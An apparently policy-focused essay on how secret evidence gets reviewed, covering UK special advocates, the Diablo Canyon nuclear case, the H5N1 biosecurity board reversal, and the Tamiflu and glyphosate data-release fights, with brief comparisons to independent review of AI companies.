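The British government has sometimes been more willing to show secrets to an independent reviewer than to lawyers who would argue against it. While planning the 2013 Act, it let David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, read the files of some cases that it said needed a closed procedure. The Home Secretary refused to let special advocates see the same material. Parliament's joint human rights committee was disappointed because it thought the advocates' views would have given Parliament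 the best available evidence on whether the law was necessary.

Anderson concluded that in a small number of cases it was better to have the closed option, "for all its inadequacies". The UK government quoted him in its defence and added that those cases would otherwise end without a judgment. He may well have been right, but Parliament had to decide without hearing from the people best placed to argue that the same cases could be tried another way.

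### The advocates' complaints and the Ouseley review

Special advocates have been among the strongest critics of the system they work in. In 2011 most of them signed a response to the government's plans that called closed procedures inherently unfair. They objected above all to the limits on speaking to the person they represent. An advocate can ask the court for permission to put a question to that person, but the government sees the request and can oppose it, so asking may reveal the advocate's line of attack. The advocates also complained that the government often disclosed material late and that they could rarely call their own evidence. An advocate who doubts a technical claim in the secret file needs an expert with security clearance. A barrister would face the same problem if she had to challenge transcripts about viruses without a virologist.

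The 2013 Act required an independent review of the first five years of closed civil cases, a period that ended in June 2018. The government did not appoint a reviewer until February 2021. Even the Society of Conservative Lawyers, whose members support the party then in power, called the delay "unaccountable". The reviewer was Ouseley, the retired judge who had thought AF sufficiently protected. He had also chaired the tribunal that first used special advocates, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. Few people knew the procedure better, but a newcomer might have been more likely to question its basic assumptions.

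The advocates sent Ouseley a long critique, which needed clearance before they could publish it, as the Inner Temple Library (2021) noted. The government also made a submission, and the advocates replied to it, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) describes. Because the government did not publish its submission, the public could read only one side of the argument.

Ouseley's report, the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), came out in November 2022. The government still had not responded by 15 April 2024, when 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that the 25 made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern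 Ireland, and that 16 were King's Counsel, the most senior rank of barrister.

The UK government responded to Ouseley's report on 29 May, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. It maintained that closed procedures properly balance open justice against national security and said the report had made this very clear, but it rejected some of his recommendations. Angus McCullough, a special advocate in the 2009 House of Lords case, wrote that some of the rejected recommendations were important and described his "profound disappointment" (McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*). The Law Gazette reported that staffing and training for the advocates remained in dispute.

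Even this answer came only after the advocates threatened to walk out. They could make that threat because most barristers have other work, and it was effective because closed cases can't easily go ahead without them. An AI evaluator whose income or reputation depends on access to one company would find it harder to leave, and the company could release its model anyway.

Outsiders have checked a small part of the system. In *Closed Material Proceedings Under the Justice and Security Act*, McNamara, Lock and Hamzi (2014) compared the government's first annual report on closed cases with public information and found inconsistencies. The Ministry of Justice told them their work would inform its future reporting.

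### The closed hearing that Diablo Canyon's neighbours did not get

In the United States, a local citizens' group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a closed hearing about the risk of terrorism at a nuclear plant, and the NRC refused. In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric had applied to store spent nuclear fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the NRC to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the environment.

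The NRC gave four reasons why environmental law did not require this. A federal appeals court rejected all of them in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006):

- *An attack was too remote and speculative.* The court found this hard to reconcile with the NRC's own "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat.
- *Nobody could calculate the probability.* The NRC could still assess the risk without a precise number, as it did elsewhere.
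- *The law did not require a worst-case analysis.* This was true, but the group had asked about the range of likely effects.
- *A public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.* Secrecy might justify changing the procedure, but did not excuse the NRC from the law. Even if the public couldn't see the results, it could still contribute information.

The group lost its other claims, under nuclear and administrative law. In 2009 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed with the NRC that environmental law does not require a study of terrorism.

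In a new assessment published in 2007, the NRC's staff estimated that even the most severe plausible attack would expose the nearest resident, about a mile and a half away, to less than 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for an adult nuclear worker. They concluded there would be no significant environmental impact. They listed the documents they had used and the legal ground for withholding each one, but kept the detailed attack scenarios secret.

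Mothers for Peace suspected that the staff's scenarios left out a fire that would spread contamination over a wide area. It asked to see the secret material in a closed hearing. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2008), the commissioners refused by three votes to one. They thought a meaningful hearing would require substantial disclosure of classified information, and that the risk outweighed any benefit even if a protective order bound everyone present to secrecy. They had read the secret documents themselves, outside the proceedings, and were satisfied that the staff had chosen the scenarios reasonably.

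This reasoning closely matches the substitution argument, which holds that a challenge has been met once someone with clearance has checked. The people who checked also ran the agency whose work was in question, so the review did not meet Pettit's requirement that somebody separate hear the challenge. Gregory Jaczko, the dissenting commissioner, wrote that the commissioners had set up no process for reviewing the documents together, and that he knew of no discussion among them about what they had found.

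Jaczko also said that at the public hearing, he had asked the staff a technical question about the group's fire scenario. They first told him they couldn't answer because the information was protected, but later admitted that they lacked the expertise to answer without hiring a contractor. Secrecy had at first hidden this gap. A cleared opponent with her own expert would probably have pressed the same question and been able to follow it up in private.

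He proposed a closed session in which cleared representatives of both sides would argue over whether the staff's analysis covered the group's scenario. This would have been better than the British system in one respect, because the group could have chosen its own lawyer and expert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had allowed such access in a few earlier cases, though its staff did not always welcome it. In 2004, during another dispute, a licensing board ruled that a group's lawyer and expert could attend a closed meeting between the staff and a power company. The staff cancelled the meeting, according to a later NRC order.

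Mothers for Peace went back to court and lost in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The Ninth Circuit held that neither environmental nor nuclear law entitled the group to a closed hearing, and that the NRC had not abused its discretion by refusing one. The judges acknowledged that the group's lawyer and expert might already have the right clearances and that the NRC might have suitable procedures, but they left the choice to the NRC because no law required the hearing.

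The judges repeated that the NRC had to consider the group's evidence. They found that it had, noting that its staff knew about the fire scenario and had assured the commissioners that it did not change the staff's conclusion. The group had won the right to submit its objection, but neither it nor anyone acting for it could examine the secret analysis behind the NRC's reply.

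## The advisory board that reviewed the bird flu papers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not let its critics' experts see its secret analysis. But in 2011, another part of the American government showed two unpublished studies of bird flu in full to a standing board of outside experts, all with security clearances, and asked whether scientific journals should publish them. Like the virologist in the earlier examples, the board had to judge hazard information about a virus and explain its conclusion to people who couldn't read the evidence. It advised against publishing the details, then reversed itself about four months later.

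### Who sat on the board

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects humans, but nearly 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections had died by the time of these studies. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. They wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both studies.

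The board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which only gives advice. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and picks the chair, after consulting the agencies that conduct or support life sciences research. Members can't be full-time federal employees, and they serve as individual experts, not as anyone's representatives. They need a Secret clearance or higher.

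Under the charter, one NIH employee also calls or approves every meeting, attends it, and prepares and approves the agenda. So NIH managed the board that was judging research NIH had paid for.

### The first recommendation

In November 2011, the members agreed unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012) that they split over what to recommend instead. A majority favored publishing redacted versions that gave the general finding but left out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The health department accepted this advice in December and passed it to the journals, which were free to ignore it.

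The board had recommended publicly explaining its reasoning, according to the text in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*. In January 2012, 22 members signed an article in *Science*, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of publication, and they called for a rapid international debate. The article gave outsiders an argument to dispute without revealing how to make the virus. However, the members said they had been unanimous about limiting publication and didn't mention the split over redaction.

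### A second opinion from Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to consider the same papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and heard from both researchers. They came to a different conclusion, that redaction would not work, because nobody had a system for sending the missing details to legitimate laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to review safety and explain the research to the public.

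The WHO's report described these conclusions as a consensus and gave no sign that anyone disagreed. But CIDRAP News reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) that Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the studies, did not support full publication. The medical news site MDedge quoted Fauci as standing by the American board's advice.

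Critics objected to who was invited to the WHO meeting. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that most participants were flu researchers, and that the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka, their funder and editors from both journals. The law professor David Fidler thought the meeting did not reflect the full range of scientific and security opinion. He also pointed out in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* that the group had called the public-health need for the findings urgent and then agreed to delay their publication indefinitely. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that deciding how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society, not one for "experts who have a horse in the race".

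The WHO had its own interest in the outcome. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, its member states had agreed to share samples of flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Withholding results from countries where the virus was circulating could have damaged that agreement. But the WHO had invited people from some of those countries, whose populations were among the most exposed to bird flu, while the American board had no members from them. The WHO also described its meeting as a first step on the most urgent practical questions and promised wider participation later.

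### The reversal in March

Around the end of February, NIH asked the American board to meet again. By early March, Fauci and Fouchier were publicly urging people to rethink the threat, as Cohen reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012). The board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March, and its members had several things they had lacked in the autumn:

- Both researchers had revised their papers and answered questions in person.
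- Scientists had supplied unpublished data about the virus in the wild.
- Two intelligence bodies, the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center, gave a classified briefing on the risk of misuse and the political effects of withholding the work.
- The government had just issued a policy for reviewing dangerous research earlier, before scientists submit it to a journal.

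The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not help anyone in the near term make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals, but the minority thought it would. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, whereas the minority doubted that existing surveillance systems could use them soon.

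This is a good way to report a disagreement about secret evidence because readers could see how many members objected and roughly why, and neither set of reasons would have helped an attacker. By comparison, the EU's rules for its scientific panel on AI do not provide for a public vote.

The vote also shows the risk of relying on a single reviewer. All 18 voters were qualified, had read the same paper and had heard the same briefing, yet a third of them disagreed with the rest about whether the paper was dangerous. If the government had asked one of them at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the opposite advice. A team of three chosen at random would have had a majority against publication about a quarter of the time. Many AI reviews rely on teams about that small.

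### Secrets above the members' clearance

The members' security clearances did not let them check everything that influenced them. *Biological Security* (2012), the record of a hearing held by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 26 April, includes Keim's description of the classified briefing. The briefers were confident that publication added little risk and that withholding the papers would have serious political consequences. They spoke at the Secret level, but the information behind their assessment was classified at a higher level. Keim said that most members came from universities and "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". He thought the assessment had greatly affected their decisions.

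On this point the cleared reviewers were in much the same position as the public, because they too had been given a conclusion by people they could not question properly. Fauci told the senators that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell officials what they needed to know. He may have been right to, but the government had set up the board so that the public would not have to rely on an official's trust alone.

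### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On 12 April, he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official the board reported through, and copied in his fellow members. *Science* and *Nature* had the letter by the next day. According to MDedge, Osterholm said he had not leaked it.

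*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) sets out the complaints of Osterholm, whose research centre publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that the agenda and list of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He thought officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

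His evidence was mostly about who had spoken. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody from the front line of bird flu surveillance had come to say whether the findings would be useful there. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the risk that scientists would repeat the experiments without proper precautions. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said these points were valid and deserved serious discussion.

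### The reply from NIH

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported Patterson's reply of 25 April. She denied that NIH had wanted any particular result. She said her staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and had found no comments on it from Osterholm. She also said that a WHO official and one from the Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance, that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself, and that the board's members were impartial experts. She said many of them had told her the briefing was "thorough and helpful".

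These are reasonable answers, especially the one about the draft agenda. But the two accounts conflict on one fact. Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, as Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. A public list of the speakers members had proposed and those NIH had invited would have settled this without revealing anything about the virus.

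Keim's testimony supports part of the letter. He told the senators that the list of speakers was biased, because the main speakers were the researchers themselves, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a third scientist who had worked with them. He didn't think this had done much harm, because the board's members were used to criticising other scientists' work and had questioned Fouchier for over two hours. That is a fair defence of how they reviewed the science, but a weaker one for the briefing, which Keim said the members had no means of examining critically.

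The public had known since March that the board was divided, but it learned about the argument over the agenda only because somebody leaked the letter. Keim regretted the leak because he saw the letter as constructive internal criticism and thought publicity made that kind of conversation harder. But the committee's chairman quoted the letter at the start of the hearing and asked the witnesses to respond to it, which is how Keim's admission about the speakers became public. NIH at first refused to give journalists its reply to the letter and released it only after sharing it with Congress, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

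The reply also came too late to affect the decision. On 20 April, five days before Patterson answered the letter, NIH's director announced that he and the health secretary agreed both papers should be published. Osterholm received a detailed answer from the agency he had criticised, but only after it had acted on the advice he was questioning. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later.

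### Did the evidence change?

NIH's defenders can argue that the board changed its mind because it had learned more. Their strongest evidence is the vote on Kawaoka's paper. Osterholm, Ehrlich and the other four dissenters all backed publishing it in full, which the board had unanimously opposed in the autumn. They were complaining that the agenda was slanted, so the slant is unlikely to explain their votes.

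Fouchier's revisions also corrected a common misunderstanding that his virus had killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who opposed publication, accepted the correction but told the senators that the virus did kill ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes. He had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people than ordinary H5N1. The correction was a good reason to worry less, but experts could still disagree about how much.

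Whoever sets an agenda also decides which new evidence the members hear, so the new evidence and the choice of speakers are not really rival explanations. The board heard a lot about the political damage that withholding the papers could cause and, if Osterholm was right, little from independent experts about how easily someone could misuse them. Even if each speaker was honest and accurate, the picture could still have been one-sided. Outsiders can't tell how one-sided it was, because the briefing and some of the data were secret.

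### Removing an option

An agenda also affects which choices members think they have. NIH formally asked the board to what extent the journals should publish, which left room for redaction. But by then officials had concluded that they could not quickly set up a way to share the redacted details. Maher reported that this essentially ruled out redaction and left members to choose between full publication and none.

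This alone could have changed the result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 18 voters had these preferences about Fouchier's paper:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Redacted paper | Full publication | No publication |
| 6 | Redacted paper | No publication | Full publication |
| 6 | Full publication | Redacted paper | No publication |

If the members can choose between a redacted paper and full publication, they vote 12 to 6 for redaction. If officials rule out redaction, the members vote 12 to 6 for full publication over no publication. The board's advice has changed from redaction to full publication, although no member has changed their mind.

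Nobody outside the board knows what its members really preferred, and the majority's written reasons suggest that many of them did come to see the paper as less dangerous. But both sides asked the government to build a secure way to share sensitive findings in future cases, so some members may well have wanted that option for this paper, when it was no longer available. Officials may also have been right that the option was impractical, since the Geneva group had reached the same view.

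Rules about who may appoint or pay a reviewer would not have prevented any of this. Osterholm objected to the information and choices that NIH had given his colleagues, and did not accuse them of being unqualified or bought. A panel can partly protect itself by letting a minority of its members call their own speaker, and by publishing its speaker list and the options officials had ruled out beforehand. An AI company that hosts reviewers has the same power over the agenda as NIH had, since it usually decides which staff they interview first and which tests to present as important.

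## What outsiders found when confidential regulatory files were opened

The bird flu board's critics never saw the intelligence briefing behind its advice, so nobody knows whether they would have interpreted the briefing differently. Medicines and pesticides are a better test of what public scrutiny adds, because officials assessed companies' unpublished studies in confidence and outsiders later obtained many of the same files.

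The best-documented case is oseltamivir, a flu drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units between 2006 and 2013, according to *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a memorandum by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

### What the regulators held

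The fullest record of a drug trial is its *clinical study report*, which includes the trial's original plan and detailed tables of results. It can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article on the same trial may be five pages long. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) describes how IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, looked for 12 basic items of information in both kinds of document. The study reports covered 90 per cent of the items completely, while the journal articles covered 46 per cent.

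Regulators read these reports and historically kept them confidential. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asked for data on individual patients so it could run its own analysis. European agencies did not ask for this data at the application stage, and would have needed more analysts to use it.

In October 2014 the head of Britain's medicines regulator told MPs that European regulators were satisfied they had "the totality of the data" on Tamiflu (Public Accounts Committee's *Tamiflu Recall* (2014)). But Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, had reported that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lacked the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. The two statements may be compatible if the agency thought shorter documents were enough. Outsiders learned about the gap only by requesting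 the files.

Confidentiality also kept evidence from other officials. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, had no automatic right to see what the British regulator held, although both answered to the same government department.

### One drug, several official answers

The FDA approved Tamiflu in 1999 but concluded that the trials had not shown that it reduced the complications of flu, such as pneumonia. It made Roche say so on the label, and in 2000 it cited the company for claiming otherwise. Other public bodies described the same drug quite differently:

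| Body | What it said about complications |
|---|---|
| FDA | The trials had not shown a reduction |
| European Medicines Agency | Tamiflu reduced complications |
| Advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Tamiflu would make complications less likely |
| US health department | Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions and save lives |
| British Cabinet Office | There was very limited evidence of fewer complications or admissions, and no published evidence of fewer deaths |

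Doshi and colleagues traced most, and perhaps all, of the favourable claims to one Roche-supported article from 2003, which pooled ten of the company's own trials. Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *BMJ*, told the MPs that only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

The FDA published its conclusion on the drug's label. But an official who compared the label with the 2003 article would have found two expert opinions about largely the same trials and no way to tell which was right. The FDA never publicly challenged the health department's stronger claims. Roche told Americans on one website that Tamiflu had no proven effect on pneumonia, and told Europeans on another that it cut secondary complications by 67 per cent.

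In Britain, the people planning the stockpile knew about the doubts, which the Cabinet Office had set out in a review of the evidence. The government's scientific advisers still recommended assuming that the drug would cut both hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50 per cent, relying partly on unpublished evidence, and the health department built its business case on that assumption. So better access might not have changed the purchase. The National Audit Office thought a stockpile was probably justified even on more cautious assumptions, because a severe pandemic could do so much damage that a drug with a fair chance of helping is worth buying. That reasoning is sound, but taxpayers couldn't see how uncertain the drug's benefits were.

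### The campaign for the study reports

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 article in an earlier review of flu drugs. A Japanese doctor then posted a comment pointing out that eight of the ten trials were unpublished. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who worked on the later review, told the MPs that some of the original reviewers had publicly admitted being part of the problem. A company or regulator would probably never have chosen this doctor as its cleared reviewer, but he could point out the weakness because Cochrane's review was public and took comments from anyone.

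In 2009 the Cochrane team asked Roche for its data. Roche declined in October, saying another group was already starting a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality agreement that would have required the team to keep all the data and the agreement's existence secret. The team refused to sign. Signing would have made them cleared reviewers who could read the evidence but not show anyone what their conclusions rested on.

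That December, Roche publicly promised full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", but it supplied only part of them, about 3,200 pages. Over the next year and a half it gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest. It said that some of the Cochrane reviewers might not be independent, and later that they had all the detail they needed. In April 2011 it made the substitution argument in defense of its own evidence, writing that reviewing detailed information about medicines was the role of regulators, who had done so.

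The reviewers had more success with the EMA, which sent them tens of thousands of pages in 2011 after a freedom-of-information request. They said they found nothing commercially sensitive in these lightly redacted reports. Roche might have disagreed, but the finding suggests that far more information was withheld as commercially confidential than needed to be.

Godlee and several journalists kept pressing Roche, and in April 2013 the company told Cochrane that it would release its reports on every Tamiflu trial it had sponsored, after editing them to protect patients and legitimate commercial interests. The MP Richard Bacon complained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) that manufacturers were "routinely and legally" withholding full trial results from doctors and researchers. By October 2014, according to Heneghan, anyone could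 download about 170,000 pages of study reports.

### What the reviewers found

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, obtained 107 study reports from the EMA, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug. Their formal analysis covered 46 trials, including 20 of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. They found that:

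- *Symptoms* in adults began to ease 16.8 hours sooner with Tamiflu, after 6.3 days instead of 7.
- *Hospital admissions* did not fall significantly.
- *Pneumonia* was less common by about one case in 100 treated adults, but this counted unverified cases that patients had reported themselves. Five trials recorded pneumonia on a fuller form, and in those the difference was not significant.
- *Prevention* worked to some extent. For every 33 people who took the drug before falling ill, one fewer developed flu symptoms.
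- *Harms* included nausea in about one extra adult in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. Among people taking it as a preventive, about one extra person in 94 had a psychiatric problem.

No trial had defined pneumonia or any other complication, so the reviewers concluded that the trials could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications.

On that point the reviewers had reached roughly the position that the FDA had held since 1999. This counts against the view that outsiders generally see what insiders miss, because the FDA's experts had worked in confidence and got the main question right. The reviewers showed everyone else why it was right. A health minister deciding whether to believe the label or the 2003 article could now read that nobody in the trials had defined pneumonia.

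Doshi and colleagues also found serious adverse events in the study reports of trials whose published articles had reported none. Some of the reported harms are less certain than nausea and vomiting. The reviewers reported kidney problems, for example, but Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told MPs that more than a million people in Britain had taken Tamiflu during the 2009 pandemic without any increase in the rate of kidney failure.

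The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is a clearer case of outsiders raising a concern that regulators had not fully acted on. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline, agreed to post its trial results online after a lawsuit in 2004, which led to a serious argument about the drug's safety. Independent researchers pooled trial results and increasingly found signs of harm to the heart, and the EMA suspended the drug in 2010. The FDA also restricted it, but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of one large trial did not confirm a higher risk of heart attacks.

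### Two readings of the same trials

Roche rejected the 2014 review, calling its methods "often unclear and inappropriate" in a statement quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. In 2015, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and their partners published a rival analysis of Roche's individual patient data in *The Lancet*. They found that Tamiflu did reduce complications and hospital admissions in adults with confirmed flu. Roche funded the work through an unrestricted grant, according to the NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, but an independent group carried it out.

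The two teams disagreed more about which patients to count than about the data. About a third of the people in the trials had flu-like symptoms but did not have flu. When the *Lancet* team counted everyone, symptoms eased 17.8 hours sooner with the drug, close to Cochrane's figure. When they counted only infected patients, the gain was 25.2 hours. The 25.2-hour figure is a better measure of what the drug does, because an antiviral can hardly help someone who doesn't have the virus. But a family doctor has to prescribe before knowing who is infected, and for that decision the 17.8-hour figure is more useful.

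Critics of the *Lancet* analysis also questioned what it counted as a complication. In a letter excerpted by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (2015), Kubo and colleagues pointed out that 143 of the 178 cases were bronchitis, which usually doesn't need antibiotics, and only 30 were pneumonia.

A third group, Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), also used the files. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* pooled 15 trials covering 6,166 patients with confirmed flu. Eight of the trials came from the Roche reports that the campaign had made public. The team used the case descriptions to identify patients who went to hospital, then used their identification numbers to check whether each had tested positive for flu.

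They found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. Their figures imply that about 80 of every 10,000 untreated patients would go to hospital, compared with about 63 if all of them took Tamiflu. But the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 103, so the trials don't quite rule out the 40 to 50 per cent reduction that British planners had assumed.

Roche's own trials, taken alone, did suggest fewer hospital admissions. Hanula and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the trials could confirm an infection by a rise in the patient's antibodies, which Tamiflu may itself reduce. Some treated patients who had flu and were hospitalized may therefore not have been counted, which would make the drug look better than it is. Someone reading only a summary would have been unlikely to notice this.

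Publishing the Tamiflu data let people outside the dispute see what each side had counted, and let a new team check both sides' work without asking Roche's permission. Even so, experts still disagree about the drug fifteen years after Roche first refused to share the data.

### A question the old files could not answer

Davies told the MPs that she "would spend it again". Her main evidence was the records of 29,234 patients from the 2009 pandemic. Deaths fell by half among those who got an antiviral within 48 hours of their first symptoms. Heneghan replied that doctors may have given the drug to patients who were less ill to begin with. Godlee wanted a proper trial in the next pandemic. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, published in 2016, took a similar view to Davies and recommended Tamiflu for hospital patients with confirmed flu.

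In June 2026, investigators in REMAP-CAP, an international trial in hospital patients, presented results for people so ill with flu that they needed organ support. More of them died with Tamiflu than with no antiviral. The comparison involved 443 people, according to *DMC report in response to presentation of REMAP CAP oseltamivir data* (2026), a letter from the safety committee of another flu trial, RECOVERY. Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* notes that Australian intensive care units had been advised to pause the drug for such patients. RECOVERY (2026) reviewed the results and kept critically ill patients in its own comparisons.

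This is one trial, and it provides little evidence about healthier people who take the drug early. But doctors had been treating the critically ill based on evidence from less sick patients, as REMAP-CAP's *Oseltamivir for critically ill patients with influenza infection* explains. Nobody could have found the problem in Roche's files, even if the files had been public, because Roche had not tested the drug on critically ill patients. Opening an AI company's test records would have the same limitation. Outsiders might notice that a test was missing, but someone would still have to run it.

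### The glyphosate studies

Glyphosate is one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which relies on publicly available research, classified it as probably carcinogenic. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had also read the manufacturers' unpublished studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA's conclusion therefore rested partly on evidence the public couldn't read.

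Anthony Tweedale, a chemicals campaigner, asked EFSA for toxicity studies. Four Green members of the European Parliament asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of the cancer studies, as FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) describes. EFSA refused, arguing that disclosure would reveal the companies' know-how and commercial strategy, and that the published version of the official assessment already met the public's need for information.

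On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. The judges relied on a rule that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment", so companies' commercial interests cannot justify keeping it secret (De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies*). EFSA had argued that the studies were not about emissions, but the court held that because people spray glyphosate on fields, its emissions were not "purely hypothetical" (Greenpeace's *Court rules glyphosate health risk studies must be public*). The court's press release, reproduced in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019), adds that the public is entitled to understand both what emissions consist of and how they could affect the environment.

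Legislators had already decided how to weigh company secrets against public health in the case of emissions, so the judges did not have to. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule, and it would be hard to argue that a chatbot's answers are emissions.

Critics had begun to reanalyse the cancer data before the judgment, because EFSA had already released some of the raw results. Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had advised the cancer agency's review, wrote to the president of the European Commission in May 2017. He said he had found eight statistically significant increases in tumours that the EU's agencies had left out of their assessments. The agencies stood by their conclusion, replying that statistical significance alone does not show that glyphosate caused the tumours.

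Their reply has some merit. Researchers compare many kinds of tumour in each animal study, and at the usual threshold about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even if the chemical is harmless. Portier argued in a 2020 article that many of the increases recurred across studies, which chance would not easily explain. He had worked for law firms suing Monsanto, glyphosate's best-known manufacturer, so readers had reason to check his analysis as carefully as the company's. Other statisticians could do so because the tumour counts were available.

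Other outsiders assessed the quality of the studies. In 2021 Siegfried Knasmüller, an Austrian cancer researcher, examined 53 company studies of genetic damage that a campaign group had obtained from European regulators, and considered only two of them reliable by current standards. The outsiders' findings did not change the official result. EFSA reported in 2023 that it found no critical areas of concern, and the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. But the critics, unlike the neighbours of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, could name the results that worried them and get an answer about them.

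The EU also changed its rules after more than a million people signed a petition about glyphosate. The Commission responded in 2018 by proposing what became Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies that support an application early in its assessment, so outsiders can comment before it decides. A company can ask EFSA to withhold certain kinds of commercial information, but has to show that disclosure could cause significant harm. Even then, EFSA must publish information that forms part of its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health or the environment.

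Companies must also notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application. Otherwise, a company could run two studies and submit only the more favorable one, and publishing the file wouldn't reveal the other. Under the new rules, EFSA can ask about a study that a company commissioned but didn't submit.

### Where the comparison stops

The secrecy around Tamiflu and glyphosate protected commercial interests, and nobody could have used the files to make a weapon. At worst, publishing them would probably have helped a competitor or caused a needless scare when someone misread the statistics. These cases are therefore very weak evidence for publishing transcripts that show how to make a virus.

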